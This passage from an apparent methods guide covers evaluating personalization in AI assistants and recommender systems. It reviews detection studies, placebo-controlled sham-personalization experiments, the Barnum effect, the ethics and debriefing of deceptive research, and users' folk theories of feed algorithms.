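Of the 162 people who said yes, 90 had an assistant with a profile, so a yes raises the chance that the assistant was personalized from 50% to only about 55%. A no is more informative. Of the 38 people who said no, 28 had the generic assistant, so a no raises the chance that the assistant was generic from 50% to about 73%.

These percentages depend on how common personalization is. If only one assistant in five were personalized, a user's "yes" would raise the chance that their assistant is personalized from 20% to about 24%.

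The two rates can be combined into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals. It assumes that each person has an impression of how personal the system seems and says yes if the impression is strong enough. In both groups the impressions vary along a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the curve:

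d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.90) − z(0.724) = 1.28 − 0.59 = 0.69

A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the systems apart. With a d′ of 0.69, someone comparing a personalized assistant with a non-personalized one would correctly identify the personalized one about 69% of the time. The experiment had 331 participants, so the estimate is uncertain. If the three groups were about the same size, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.0. The manipulation check in Google DeepMind's five-day trial found differences of a similar size.

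Unlike the hit rate, d′ separates the ability to tell systems apart from a general readiness to say yes. Someone who calls every assistant personalized has a hit rate of 100% without being able to tell them apart. In the marketing experiment, people were very ready to say yes, perhaps because everyone, including the generic group, had completed a survey and an interview about their work before using the assistant. They may have assumed that it had their answers.

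### What counts as a false alarm

Some people in the generic group who said yes were partly right. A generic assistant starts with no information about the user, but it still adapts within a conversation. Someone who mentions working in a shop, for example, may get examples about shops. When Kelley and colleagues compared the assistants' replies with users' profiles, they found signs of personalization in 34% of replies from the personalized assistant and 7.6% of replies from the generic one. Most of the personalization came in about the first three turns.

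The evaluator should ask about a specific kind of personalization, such as "Did the assistant have information about you before the conversation began?" A person who saw the assistant respond only to their own messages can then correctly answer no.

The 90% figure combines the personalized and partially personalized groups, so it doesn't show whether people noticed full personalization more readily than partial personalization.

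A more demanding test would show each person two answers from the same system, one made with their own profile and one with a stranger's, and ask which was made for them. Both answers would use a profile, so people would be less likely to identify theirs just from the general effect of having a profile on length, tone or confidence. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

### Four models, judged blind

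The most detailed evidence on detection in assistants comes from an experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models and described how they wanted AI to behave. In 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The original model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no information about the user.
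- The collectively tuned model was the same model after further training on the ratings of everyone in the 2023 study. It gave no special treatment to any individual.
- The individually tuned model was trained on the same ratings but also learned how each person's preferences differed.
- The profile model had a description of the user in its prompt. Half the participants got a version based on Llama 8B and half a version based on the larger Llama 70B. The description contained either demographic details alone or those details and a summary of the person's earlier preferences and conversations.

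The individually tuned model represents a person in much the same way as matrix factorization does. It learns a set of shared components, v₁ to v_K, and a weight for each component and each user:

user's representation = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K

The result takes up ten tokens before the user's message but doesn't correspond to readable text. Training adjusts the weights, the components and the model itself to make answers the person rated highly more likely than those they rated lower. Part of the training uses one generic representation for everyone so that the model also learns what people have in common.

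Each participant wrote opening messages on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they saw all four models' answers and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The researchers randomized the models' positions on the screen.

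| Model | Information about the user | Picked as favourite | Picked as most personalized | Personalization rating, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | Their earlier ratings | 31.8% | About 33% | +7.0 |
| Collectively tuned | None specific to them | 28.5% | About 31% | +5.5 |
| Original | None | 22.0% | About 20% | 0 |
| Profile in the prompt | Demographics, with or without a summary | 17.7% | About 16% | −3.9 |

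People rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the model knew their preferences and was personalized to them. The percentages for "most personalized" are calculated from the odds in the appendix. The same calculation reproduces the published percentages for favourites to within about 0.2 points.

Two of the four models used information about the particular user, so someone guessing at random would pick one of them half the time. Participants picked one in about 49% of opening trials and about 50% of the time after the full conversations. By this measure, they could not tell which models were personalized.

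If people recognized one personalized model but were misled by the other, the overall figure could understate their ability to detect personalization. The best check is to compare the individually and collectively tuned models, which started from the same original model and used the same ratings. People ranked the individually tuned model as more personalized 51% of the time (±2 points). The difference was not significant in the opening choices (p = 0.22) or in the top ranks after the conversations (p = 0.11). Only the 0–100 ratings differed significantly, by 1.45 points (p = 0.04).

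The profile model came last even though it had the most explicit information about the user. People ranked it as more personalized than the original model only 45% of the time. Adding a summary of someone's preferences to their demographic details did not reliably change how personalized it seemed. The version based on the larger model seemed 7.6 points less personalized than the one based on the smaller model.

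Individual tuning may be easier to notice on subjects where people disagree. The individually tuned model's lead over the original in perceived personalization was larger after conversations about controversial topics than after open-ended ones. However, the researchers tested many such comparisons, so one significant result could be due to chance.

### Liking, length and older models

Judgements of personalization followed the same order as preferences. In 79.4% of opening trials, people picked the same answer as their favourite and as the most personalized, compared with about 27% if the two choices had been unrelated. This agreement was higher than that between two measures of preference taken after the conversations, when people gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 68.8% of trials.

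The simplest explanation is that people treated the two questions as nearly the same. They may have picked the answer they liked as the most personalized, or they may have liked an answer because it felt personal. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants made both choices at the same time. But if they had liked answers because they recognized real personalization, the profile model should have done better and the collectively tuned model worse.

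People preferred the tuned models by several measures. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the original, the collectively tuned model 4.3 points above it, and the profile model 3.6 points below it. When asked hypothetically, they also said they would pay $0.43 more a week for the individually tuned model than for the original. Most of the advantage came from training on people's ratings in general, and training for the individual added little.

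Length accounts for part of these preferences. First answers averaged about 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the original and 262 from the profile model. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would pick an answer as their favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the 93-character gap between the tuned and profile models would multiply the odds by about 1.5. The individually tuned model's odds were about 1.8 times the profile model's, so much of its advantage could be due to length.

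When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the profile model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, but the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the original. The adjustment applied to preferences, but length probably affected judgements of personalization too, since these were so similar to the preferences and a longer answer has more room for details that seem to fit the reader.

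The tuned models also gave answers that another language model scored as more specific, more flattering and more like a friend's. All three qualities were correlated with higher preference ratings even after adjusting for length, specificity most strongly. A specific suggestion can easily feel personal even if everyone who asks the question gets the same one.

The profile model's poor result may be due more to the models used than to the profiles. Llama 3.1 was over a year old when the experiment took place, and the researchers did not optimize the instructions for using the profile. They expect this method to work better with leading models. Participants in the DeepMind trial did notice personalization that came from a prompt.

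The collectively tuned model may also have suited these participants better than a generic model normally would, because its training data included their own earlier ratings. It could also learn which answers people tend to like on particular subjects. If someone asked about the same subjects in 2025 as in 2023, its answers might suit them even if it had no information about who they were.

### Can simulated users take the test?

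Developers often use a language model to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it rank the four models. GPT-4o's overall ranking was nearly the same as the real participants'. But it identified an individual participant's favourite model in only 40.1% of trials when it read that person's actual conversations, and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations with the models. Chance was 25%.

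Presentation order also strongly influenced the simulated users. After their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, whereas real participants chose the model in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. These rankings measured preference, and the researchers did not report whether GPT-4o could predict which model would feel personalized. However, the simulation often got a person's favourite wrong, which makes it a poor substitute for asking people what they noticed.

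People may also care how a system learns about them, even if they can't tell from its answers. On average, participants rated the acceptability of methods that use preferences they state or ratings they give at 74 out of 100. Methods that draw on information such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions averaged 52.5. The model that used demographic details seemed the least personalized of the four, so someone who objects to this use of their data could not rely on the answers to detect it.

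### Studies that found no difference

Some studies report that people did not distinguish a personalized system from a standard one. Before accepting such a result, an evaluator should check that the standard system was generic and that the researchers asked participants about personalization.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared two AI programs in a study of 237 university students under stress. The experimental program asked about a student's situation, designed an exercise for that situation and chose a format for the exercise, such as writing, audio or a timed activity. The control program always asked the student to describe the situation, identify unhelpful patterns of thought and write a more helpful thought.

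Students rated how personalized the activity felt at 3.39 out of 5 with the experimental program and 3.40 with the control. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true difference was probably less than 0.3 points in either direction. The control program also based its suggestions on what each student had described, so the result shows only that students did not find one form of personalization more personal than the other. They might still notice personalization when comparing either program with a generic exercise.

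The wording of the questions also affected the results. Students rated the experimental program significantly higher than the control for reflecting what they had shared in a relevant way (3.70 compared with 3.43, p = 0.04). A researcher who had used only this question would have reported that students noticed a difference. The experimental program also reduced stress more, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.35, so a program can help people more without feeling more personalized.

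Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate controversial subjects with a chatbot that started from the opposite position. For some participants, the chatbot knew their background, general views and opinion on the subject. The paper states that participants could not tell whether their chatbot was personalized, but none of the nine questions in the final survey was about this. The statement may only mean that the researchers did not tell participants which version they had.

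In the survey, people rated the standard chatbot's sycophancy 4.6 on a nine-point scale and the personalized one's 4.4, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.62). This is evidence that personalization did not make the chatbot seem noticeably more agreeable. But people can recognize that a chatbot knows about them without finding it sycophantic, so sycophancy ratings cannot replace a test of whether people can detect personalization.

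Jiang and colleagues also measured how far the chatbots moved from their original positions. On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot moved an average of 1.19 points and the personalized one 1.48, generally towards the user's view. People rated the two chatbots similarly for sycophancy even though the personalized one moved somewhat more.

An evaluator who asks people directly can still miss a real ability to recognize personalization if too few people answer. The evaluator would need about 76 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates were 90% and 72.4%. If d′ were only 0.2, the evaluator would need about 620 per group, even if people were equally ready to say yes and no. A small difference is even harder to detect when nearly everyone says yes, as in the marketing experiment. Asking people to choose which of two answers is personalized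 avoids this problem, because they cannot choose both.

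## Using sham personalization to separate belief from substance

People may enjoy a row of films more when it is labeled "picked for you," whether or not the service personalized the selection. Researchers measure this effect with sham personalization, a placebo in which they tell people that an output was made for them although it used no information about them.

### Crossing what people are told with what they get

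The full design has four groups. Half the participants get personalized output and half get generic output. Within each half, the researcher tells some people that the output was made for them and tells the others nothing. The table shows invented satisfaction scores out of 100.

| | Generic output | Personalized output |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 | 58 |
| Labelled "made for you" | 56 | 66 |

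The label alone adds 6 points and personalization alone adds 8. If the two effects simply added up, people with both would score 64. They score 66, so another 2 points come from the combination:

combination = 66 − 56 − 58 + 50 = 2

This could happen if people respond more to the label when the output matches it. A test that labels only the personalized version compares 66 with 50 and shows a gain of 16 points, of which 6 come from belief, 8 from substance and 2 from their combination. The retail experiment by Iyengar and colleagues used this four-group design, randomizing "for you" wording separately from the choice of products.

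The benefit of personalization is 8 points when neither version is labeled and 10 when both are labeled as personalized. The 10-point figure is more relevant to a service that always tells users its output is personalized, but measuring it requires falsely labeling the generic version.

The combination is hard to measure because it is usually small and its estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, an evaluator needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the label's 6-point effect. Detecting the 2-point combination would take about 3,100 people per group.

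A label also doesn't fully determine people's beliefs. In the marketing experiment by Kelley and colleagues, 72% of people with the generic assistant already thought it was tailored to them, so a label could have changed the minds of at most 28%. Suppose a label raises the share of believers from 40% to 80% and average satisfaction by 6 points. If it affects satisfaction only through this belief, the effect on the people whose minds it changed is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 points. To calculate this, the evaluator has to ask everyone whether they thought the output was personalized, preferably after they rate it.

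### OkCupid's false compatibility scores

The dating site OkCupid used people's answers to questions to calculate a "match percentage" for each pair of users. *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, by the site's co-founder (Rudder, 2014), describes an experiment in which OkCupid displayed a 90% match to some pairs whose true match was 30%. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation.

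Rudder worried that the algorithm might work only because people believed in it, so the company also told good matches that they were bad. Wade (2014) explains in *Does Homogamy Matter* that the site took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair a score that was wrong two-thirds of the time. This extends the two-by-two design to three levels of true score and three of believed score.

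OkCupid pairs did best when they were good matches and were told so. Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* puts their chance of a conversation at 20%. Rudder found that a false high score worked as well as true compatibility without a high score. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who saw high scores were almost twice as likely to start and sustain communication as those who saw low ones. The algorithm's matching therefore seems to have contributed to its apparent success, but the displayed score contributed about as much.

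Exchanging four messages is weak evidence of compatibility, however. One user commented under Rudder's post that they had sat through two-hour dates with boring people because the site had scored the matches above 90%. A false score can evidently keep people talking without making them like each other. The displayed score also affected who sent a first message, so people who wrote despite a low score may have been unusually keen. A reader of Wade's article objected that OkCupid had not published enough data to show whether the differences were statistically significant.

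The size of the effect may also depend on the site's reputation. Several readers said the percentages had matched their experience well, which gave them a reason to trust a high score over a doubtful first impression. The same label on an unfamiliar site might have less influence.

### Random recommendations in a mental health app

Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021), in *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, tested how people respond to recommendations they believe are personal. Their 218 participants used an app with 102 stress-reducing activities for a week. The researchers told 177 of them that the app would use their personality to recommend activities, and either gave them a personality questionnaire or asked which phone data they would share. The other 41, the control group, filled in a different questionnaire and were told nothing about personalization.

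In fact, the home screen recommended random activities to everyone. Two of the four groups that expected personalization also got a daily email recommending one of the app's most popular activities.

At the end, people who expected personalization agreed more strongly that the activities had been personalized for them. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen person from these groups would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The false description changed people's beliefs, but many people in the two conditions must have answered similarly.

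Pieritz and colleagues used the control group to check this belief, not to measure how much it increased use of the app. They mainly compared people who received the emailed recommendations with people who received only a general reminder. The first group completed a median of 7 activities and the second 19, although 78% of participants said they would rather have the app choose for them. Seven activities is one a day, so people in the first group may have treated the email as the day's assignment and stopped there. Both groups believed the app was personalized, but none of the recommendations were, so neither belief nor algorithm quality can easily explain the gap.

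The app used two kinds of sham personalization, popular activities and random ones. Popular activities are a reasonable generic baseline for measuring the benefit of real personalization, but random ones would be a weak baseline and could exaggerate the benefit.

### The random emotion meter

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three emotional events from the past three days. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved between negative and positive. The researchers told participants that an algorithm was assessing their writing, but the gauge moved slightly up or down at random after each word of more than four letters. Skipping short words made it look as if the algorithm ignored uninformative words such as "the" and "of".

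The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several participants tested it while writing. One typed "father", saw the reading rise and concluded that the algorithm associated family with something nice. When the reading didn't match their own assessment, some participants explained the mismatch away, for example by saying they hadn't written enough. Three seemed to think the meter could detect how they really felt even when their words didn't show it.

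This was a small pilot, and the researchers changed the system between each of the first four participants. A meter that drifts at random also ends up on the correct side about half the time, and someone who saw that happen had some reason to call it accurate. No group used a working meter, so the study can't show how much higher people would have rated one. It does show that users may not detect a sham by testing it themselves, because people can find a pattern in random movements that fits what they have been told.

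### Sham adaptive AI

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) compared people's opinions of their performance with their actual performance. In the first experiment, 369 people solved word puzzles. One group expected an AI to adjust the difficulty by analysing their faces through a webcam. Another expected it to make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The third group expected no help. All three received puzzles of the same difficulty, with no adaptation.

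Both descriptions of an AI raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but neither had a significant effect on their error rate. In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam system. They thought they had performed better with it, but again the difference in errors was not significant.

People with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to score well. The experiments don't rule out a small effect on performance, but they show that an evaluator who relied on people's own assessments could credit an AI with an improvement when there was no AI.

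A false description doesn't always raise ratings, though. In a mouse-pointing task, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people expected to perform better with AI support, but their ratings after the task did not differ, although most participants reported noticing some AI support. Pointing may give people clearer feedback than a word puzzle, because they can see at once whether they hit the target.

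In the stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, real personalization changed people's decisions without improving their opinion of the AI. A two-by-two test should therefore record both people's behaviour and their ratings of the AI. An evaluator who collected only ratings might find a large effect of belief and no effect of substance, while one who measured only behaviour might find the opposite.

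Kosch and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a sham. A *placebo study* compares the sham with an ordinary system to measure the effect of belief, which is 6 points in the invented example. A *placebo-controlled study* compares the sham with a working system that has the same description, which gives the 10 points. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found only four interface studies that used a placebo control. Most user studies give participants a new system and an old one, and participants can often tell which is which.

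### A pain machine "personalized" to your genes

Most shams imply not only that a system is personalized but also that it is new, intelligent or effective, any of which could raise expectations. The clearest test of the word "personalized" on its own comes from medicine. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) told both groups that a treatment worked but told only one group that it was personalized.

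The treatment was a broken electrical stimulator with dials, flashing lights and a hidden device that made it buzz. In the main experiment, 85 healthy adults gave a saliva sample and wore electrodes for what they thought were genetic and physiological tests. Experimenters told one group that they would use the results to personalize the machine, and adjusted its switches while the participants watched. They told the other group that the tests checked eligibility and that the machine generally reduced pain. Both groups heard explanations of about 300 words, so the personalized group did not simply get more attention.

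An assistant who did not know which group a person was in then applied painful heat to the person's forearm. At first, the assistant secretly used less heat when the machine was on, to make it seem effective. In the test itself, the heat stayed the same whether the machine was on or off, so any difference in pain came from belief. Pain ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Fall in ratings with the machine on | Told it was personalized | Told it was generally effective |
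|---|---|---|
| Pain intensity | 5.8 points (11%) | 1.4 points (3%) |
| Unpleasantness | 7.3 points (16%) | 1.4 points (3%) |

Calling the treatment personalized therefore reduced reported pain by a further 4.4 points. Plausible effects range from very small to nearly twice that size. A pilot with 17 people had found larger reductions, of 38% with the personalized machine and 19% with the other, but such a small study gives a very imprecise estimate.

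There is only weak evidence that the result arose because people expected more from a personalized machine. After the demonstration, the personalized group rated the machine's expected effectiveness at 6.7 out of 10 and the other group rated it at 6.0, a difference that was not significant. Sandra and colleagues suggest that receiving a personalized treatment may have improved people's mood. People who wanted to feel different from others responded most strongly to the personalized version, although this was an exploratory finding from tests of many personality traits.

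Belief influences pain more easily than it influences many outcomes that matter in recommendation, such as whether a film seems good on reflection. The more general lesson for evaluators is that giving the control group the label "chosen by our editors" makes a fairer comparison with "chosen for you" than giving it no label, provided that both labels are equally flattering and the editors' label is true.

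Belief may also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, sent 205 smokers either a standard booklet on quitting or one designed to look highly personalized, which Webb calls "placebo tailored". Some first received a letter meant to raise their expectations of the booklet. The personalized-looking booklets increased readiness to quit and progress towards quitting. The letter increased readiness to quit and improved smokers' opinion of the booklets, but the abstract reports no main effect of the letter on progress.

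Webb's experiment had four groups, but it did not separate belief from substance because both the letter and the booklet's personal features affected belief. Researchers can also vary the label on a truly tailored message. In *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, everyone received a tailored report on their health risks, but the researchers told some people that it was personal and others that it was standard. Comparing these groups shows how much the label adds to real personalization. In the invented example, it adds 66 − 58 = 8 points.

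### The dispute over placebo sliders

Users often adjust a feed through settings whose effects they cannot check. *The Illusion of Control*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. A fake "popularity" slider that shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no slider. When a feed did not match their settings, people often took responsibility for the mismatch.

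That is a large effect for a control that does nothing it promises. Hsu and colleagues, whose team included Vaccaro, tested it again with 762 US adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with one of five set-ups: a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control, with the feed either in date order or shuffled. The extra groups allowed the researchers to test four explanations:

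| Explanation | Prediction | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who use a slider feel more in control and therefore more satisfied, even if it is fake | Yes, but the effect was small |
| Clicking | Clicking a control is satisfying even if it changes almost nothing | No |
| Sovereignty | Having a slider available is satisfying even for people who don't use it | No |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more enjoyable than one in date order | No |

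The randomness explanation matters because it would mean that the fake slider was not a true sham. If shuffling brings up more varied posts, people may be right to prefer the shuffled feed.

The largest difference in satisfaction between any two of the five groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. This gap was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, so the fake slider's average effect was even smaller.

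The average rise in satisfaction was small partly because only 28% of people with the fake slider used it. If the slider had raised satisfaction by one point for those people and had no effect on the rest, the group's average would have risen by 0.28 points. The researchers estimated that the rise was probably less than 0.45 points, so the main experiment alone does not rule out a one-point effect on people who used the slider.

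The follow-up experiments make this less likely. They included only people browsing their own Twitter feeds, and about 64% of those with the working slider used it. A one-point effect on the people who used it would have raised the group's average by 0.64 points, but the researchers' best estimate was no average increase, with a plausible maximum of 0.43.

Vaccaro's original slider may have had a real benefit, because participants saw only ten posts at a time and moving the slider let them see more. Participants in the new study could see more by scrolling. A fake control can still give people something else they want, so a good sham has to remove such side benefits.

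The results fit the expectations explanation but support it only indirectly. Hsu and colleagues did not measure expectations, because asking about them can strengthen them. They also couldn't randomly assign people to use the slider, so those who chose to use it may have differed from those who didn't. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. People who were enjoying the feed may also have been more inclined to say they felt in control.

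These results concern fake controls, and some vague-sounding controls do work: TikTok's "Not Interested" button, for example, measurably reduces unwanted videos.

### The Barnum effect

A description can seem personal because it would fit almost anyone. In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual result. Every student received the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, including one about being sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect.

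The students may have been right that the statements described them. If a statement is true of 90% of people, most readers should agree with it. But the students were wrong to treat their agreement as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. An evaluator who asks only "How accurate is this profile?" can't distinguish a vague profile from an informative one. A better question is whether the profile fits the reader better than it fits other people.

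Forer's experiment also had no group that received real profiles, so it could not show how much a real profile would add. A modern version could show each person three unlabelled profiles written by the same AI: one from their own data, one from a stranger's data and one containing only common traits. If people rated their own at 4.4, the common one at 4.2 and the stranger's at 3.5, the benefit of personal data would be only 0.2 points, because the common profile is the best generic version. Comparing their own with the stranger's would overstate the benefit as 0.9 points.

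Flattery can make sham personalization seem more personal. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested people's reactions to fictitious predictions about them, including ones attributed to AI. People found positive predictions more reliable and useful than negative ones, and the difference was especially large for perceived personalization. The paper suggests that people may readily see good news as reflecting their own qualities. A sham profile should therefore be as flattering as the real one, because otherwise the more flattering profile may seem more personal for that reason alone.

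Chatbots can produce Barnum statements on request. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined how people on Chinese social media use DeepSeek, a language model, to tell fortunes. Many of those who took a clear position on its accuracy called it highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to people remembering hits, such as an apparent reference to changing schools in childhood, while forgetting or explaining away misses.

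These posts can't show how often the readings convince people, because someone with a dull or plainly wrong reading has less reason to post it. Part of a reading may also be personalized, since a chatbot can use what someone tells it during the conversation.

The same deference may make errors in real profiles harder to find. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from people's social media posts. Users hesitated to correct descriptions they disagreed with, and some thought the program more credible than their own account of themselves. A company that estimates its profiles' error rate from user corrections could therefore greatly underestimate it.

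### When deception is defensible

An evaluator doesn't always need to deceive participants. In the invented example, comparing the two unlabelled versions gives the 8 points that come from substance. Adding a truthful label to the personalized version raises its score by another 8 points, which include the effect of belief and the extra effect of combining belief with substance. A false label is needed only to split those 8 points into 6 for belief and 2 for the combination. The researcher still needs consent to use people's data, even in a group that isn't told how the output was made.

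Researchers can also tell all participants that some will receive personalized output and others will not, then reveal the groups at the end, as in drug trials. Because participants know they may be in the sham group, they probably believe less strongly that their output is personalized than they would if told outright that it was. The test may therefore underestimate the effect of a real product's label, but for many purposes this is an acceptable tradeoff for not lying to participants.

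When a study needs a false label, the possible harm depends on what participants might do because of it. Someone who wrongly believes that a relaxation exercise was chosen for them loses very little. Pieritz and colleagues obtained approval from an internal ethics board and used activities that had already improved well-being in a randomized trial. Sandra and colleagues also had approval, and they tested healthy volunteers to avoid deceiving severely ill patients. Sham recommendations about which medicine to take or which debts to pay first would be much harder to justify, because participants could act on them before learning the truth.

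OkCupid did not ask users for consent before its experiment. In a radio interview, *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder argued that a few users had to be worse off so that the company could find out whether it was misleading millions. He agreed that the company ran the experiment for its own purposes and not for the public good. His argument justifies testing the algorithm, but not necessarily lying about the scores. OkCupid could have hidden the percentages from some users and checked whether well-matched pairs still talked more.

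The false low scores were probably more harmful than the false high ones, because a user who saw a false 30% might have passed over someone they would have liked, while writing to a poor match wasted only a few messages. Rudder said the company later gave the correct percentage to every user who had sent a message under a false score. As he described it, this correction would have missed the people who were put off by a low score and never wrote.

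Medical ethics sets a stricter standard, and Hsu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association prohibits placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. But in a 2013 survey they cite, 76% of people found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said placebos were never acceptable. Some writers on interface design similarly defend "benevolent deception" that users would endorse if they knew about it. Hsu and colleagues think this argument rarely justifies fake controls on social media, because people use feeds for many purposes, often including news. One exception they consider is a platform that ignores a request for more dieting videos when the user has an eating disorder.

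A company that keeps sham personalization running after the test ends is no longer doing research. Its "chosen for you" label could then fall under US consumer law, which restricts claims likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a case after friends' apps received data from users who had chosen its "Friends Only" setting.

Researchers should debrief everyone who saw a false label, including people who dropped out or did not respond to it. They should explain which statement was false, how the output was actually made, why the deception was needed, and what happened to any data they collected. They should also let participants withdraw their data. If the study used a sham personality profile, it helps to show participants that others received the same text, because they may otherwise keep believing the profile.

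Before revealing the deception, the researcher should ask whether participants suspected anything. Sandra and colleagues did this in an interview at the end of each session and excluded 12 people who had mentioned the placebo effect, six from each group. They explained part of the deception then and the rest after they had finished collecting data. All the participants came from the same university community, so a full explanation on the first day could have reached people who hadn't yet taken part.

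## Collecting users' theories of the algorithm and checking them

People who use a feed or an assistant usually have some explanation of how it works. Someone who stops seeing a friend's posts on Facebook may decide that the friend has stopped posting, or that Facebook hides posts from people whom a user never interacts with. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories and collect them because they affect what people do. For example, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, mention teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed commercial words would make them more visible.

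### Interviews, feed comparisons and surveys

The usual method is a long interview. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decides who sees a post. The interviewer then offered extra cards with factors from earlier research, such as location and time of posting. One participant used three times as many factors in the second arrangement as in the first.

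Participants may agree that a factor matters when an interviewer suggests it, even if they had never thought of it before. In *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) separated prompted answers from unprompted ones. They asked 18 viewers aged 37 to 60 to draw everything that influenced their recommendations, and suggested other factors only when the viewers had run out of ideas. Nobody mentioned channel subscriptions or their own comments until the interviewers did, but several people then agreed that these mattered. If the interviewers had started with a list of factors, they would have recorded these as common beliefs without learning that nobody raised them unprompted.

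Interviews also produce little when people have never noticed that an algorithm is involved. Eslami and colleagues therefore used their program, FeedVis, to show 40 Facebook users every post by their friends next to the posts Facebook had selected. The comparison gives people something specific to explain, but it shows only which posts are missing, not why. It also changes the beliefs researchers want to measure, so they have to ask about those beliefs beforehand, as Eslami and colleagues did.

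Surveys can reach far more people. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. They then surveyed another 1,547 and used factor analysis to group the metaphors into a smaller number of theories. A survey like this can show how widespread a view is, but a metaphor is often too vague to test. For example, comparing a feed to a spy doesn't specify what information is collected or how it affects the feed.

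### What Facebook users believed

Of the 40 people in the FeedVis study, 25 did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. They thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Seven assumed that friends whose posts were missing did not post at all, and one woman had concluded that she and a friend were not really close. The sample was small, came from around one town in Illinois, and is too old to show how many people are unaware of filtering today, but the responses show that people can mistake the effects of filtering for their friends' behavior.

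The 15 people who knew about the filter checked Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with 7 for the others. All 15 had adjusted their feed settings. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post reaches. How long someone had used Facebook made no detectable difference. Adjusting the settings may help people discover the filter, but people who already know about it also have more reason to adjust them.

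The group's next paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten folk theories. The table follows the descriptions in Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* and adds, for each theory, a result that would count against it.

| Theory | What users thought | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | You see more from people you interact with | Interacting more with randomly chosen friends does not bring more of their posts |
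| Global Popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people | Similar posts reach equally many people whether or not they get extra likes |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos | The same message reaches as many people with a photo |
| Narcissus | You see more from people like you | Friends from your own groups appear no more often than others you interact with equally |
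| Original Content | Your own photo travels further than one you share from another page | The two reach equally many people |
| Control Panel | Hiding posts changes what you see | Similar posts appear as often as before |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Friends who post constantly bury everyone else | Other friends' posts appear as often when a loud friend stops posting |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and unknowable | None, until someone names a fact that Facebook should detect |
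| Fresh Blood | New friends get extra prominence | New friends appear no more often than old ones who post as much |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some of a friend's posts at random | The post's subject or popularity predicts whether it appears |

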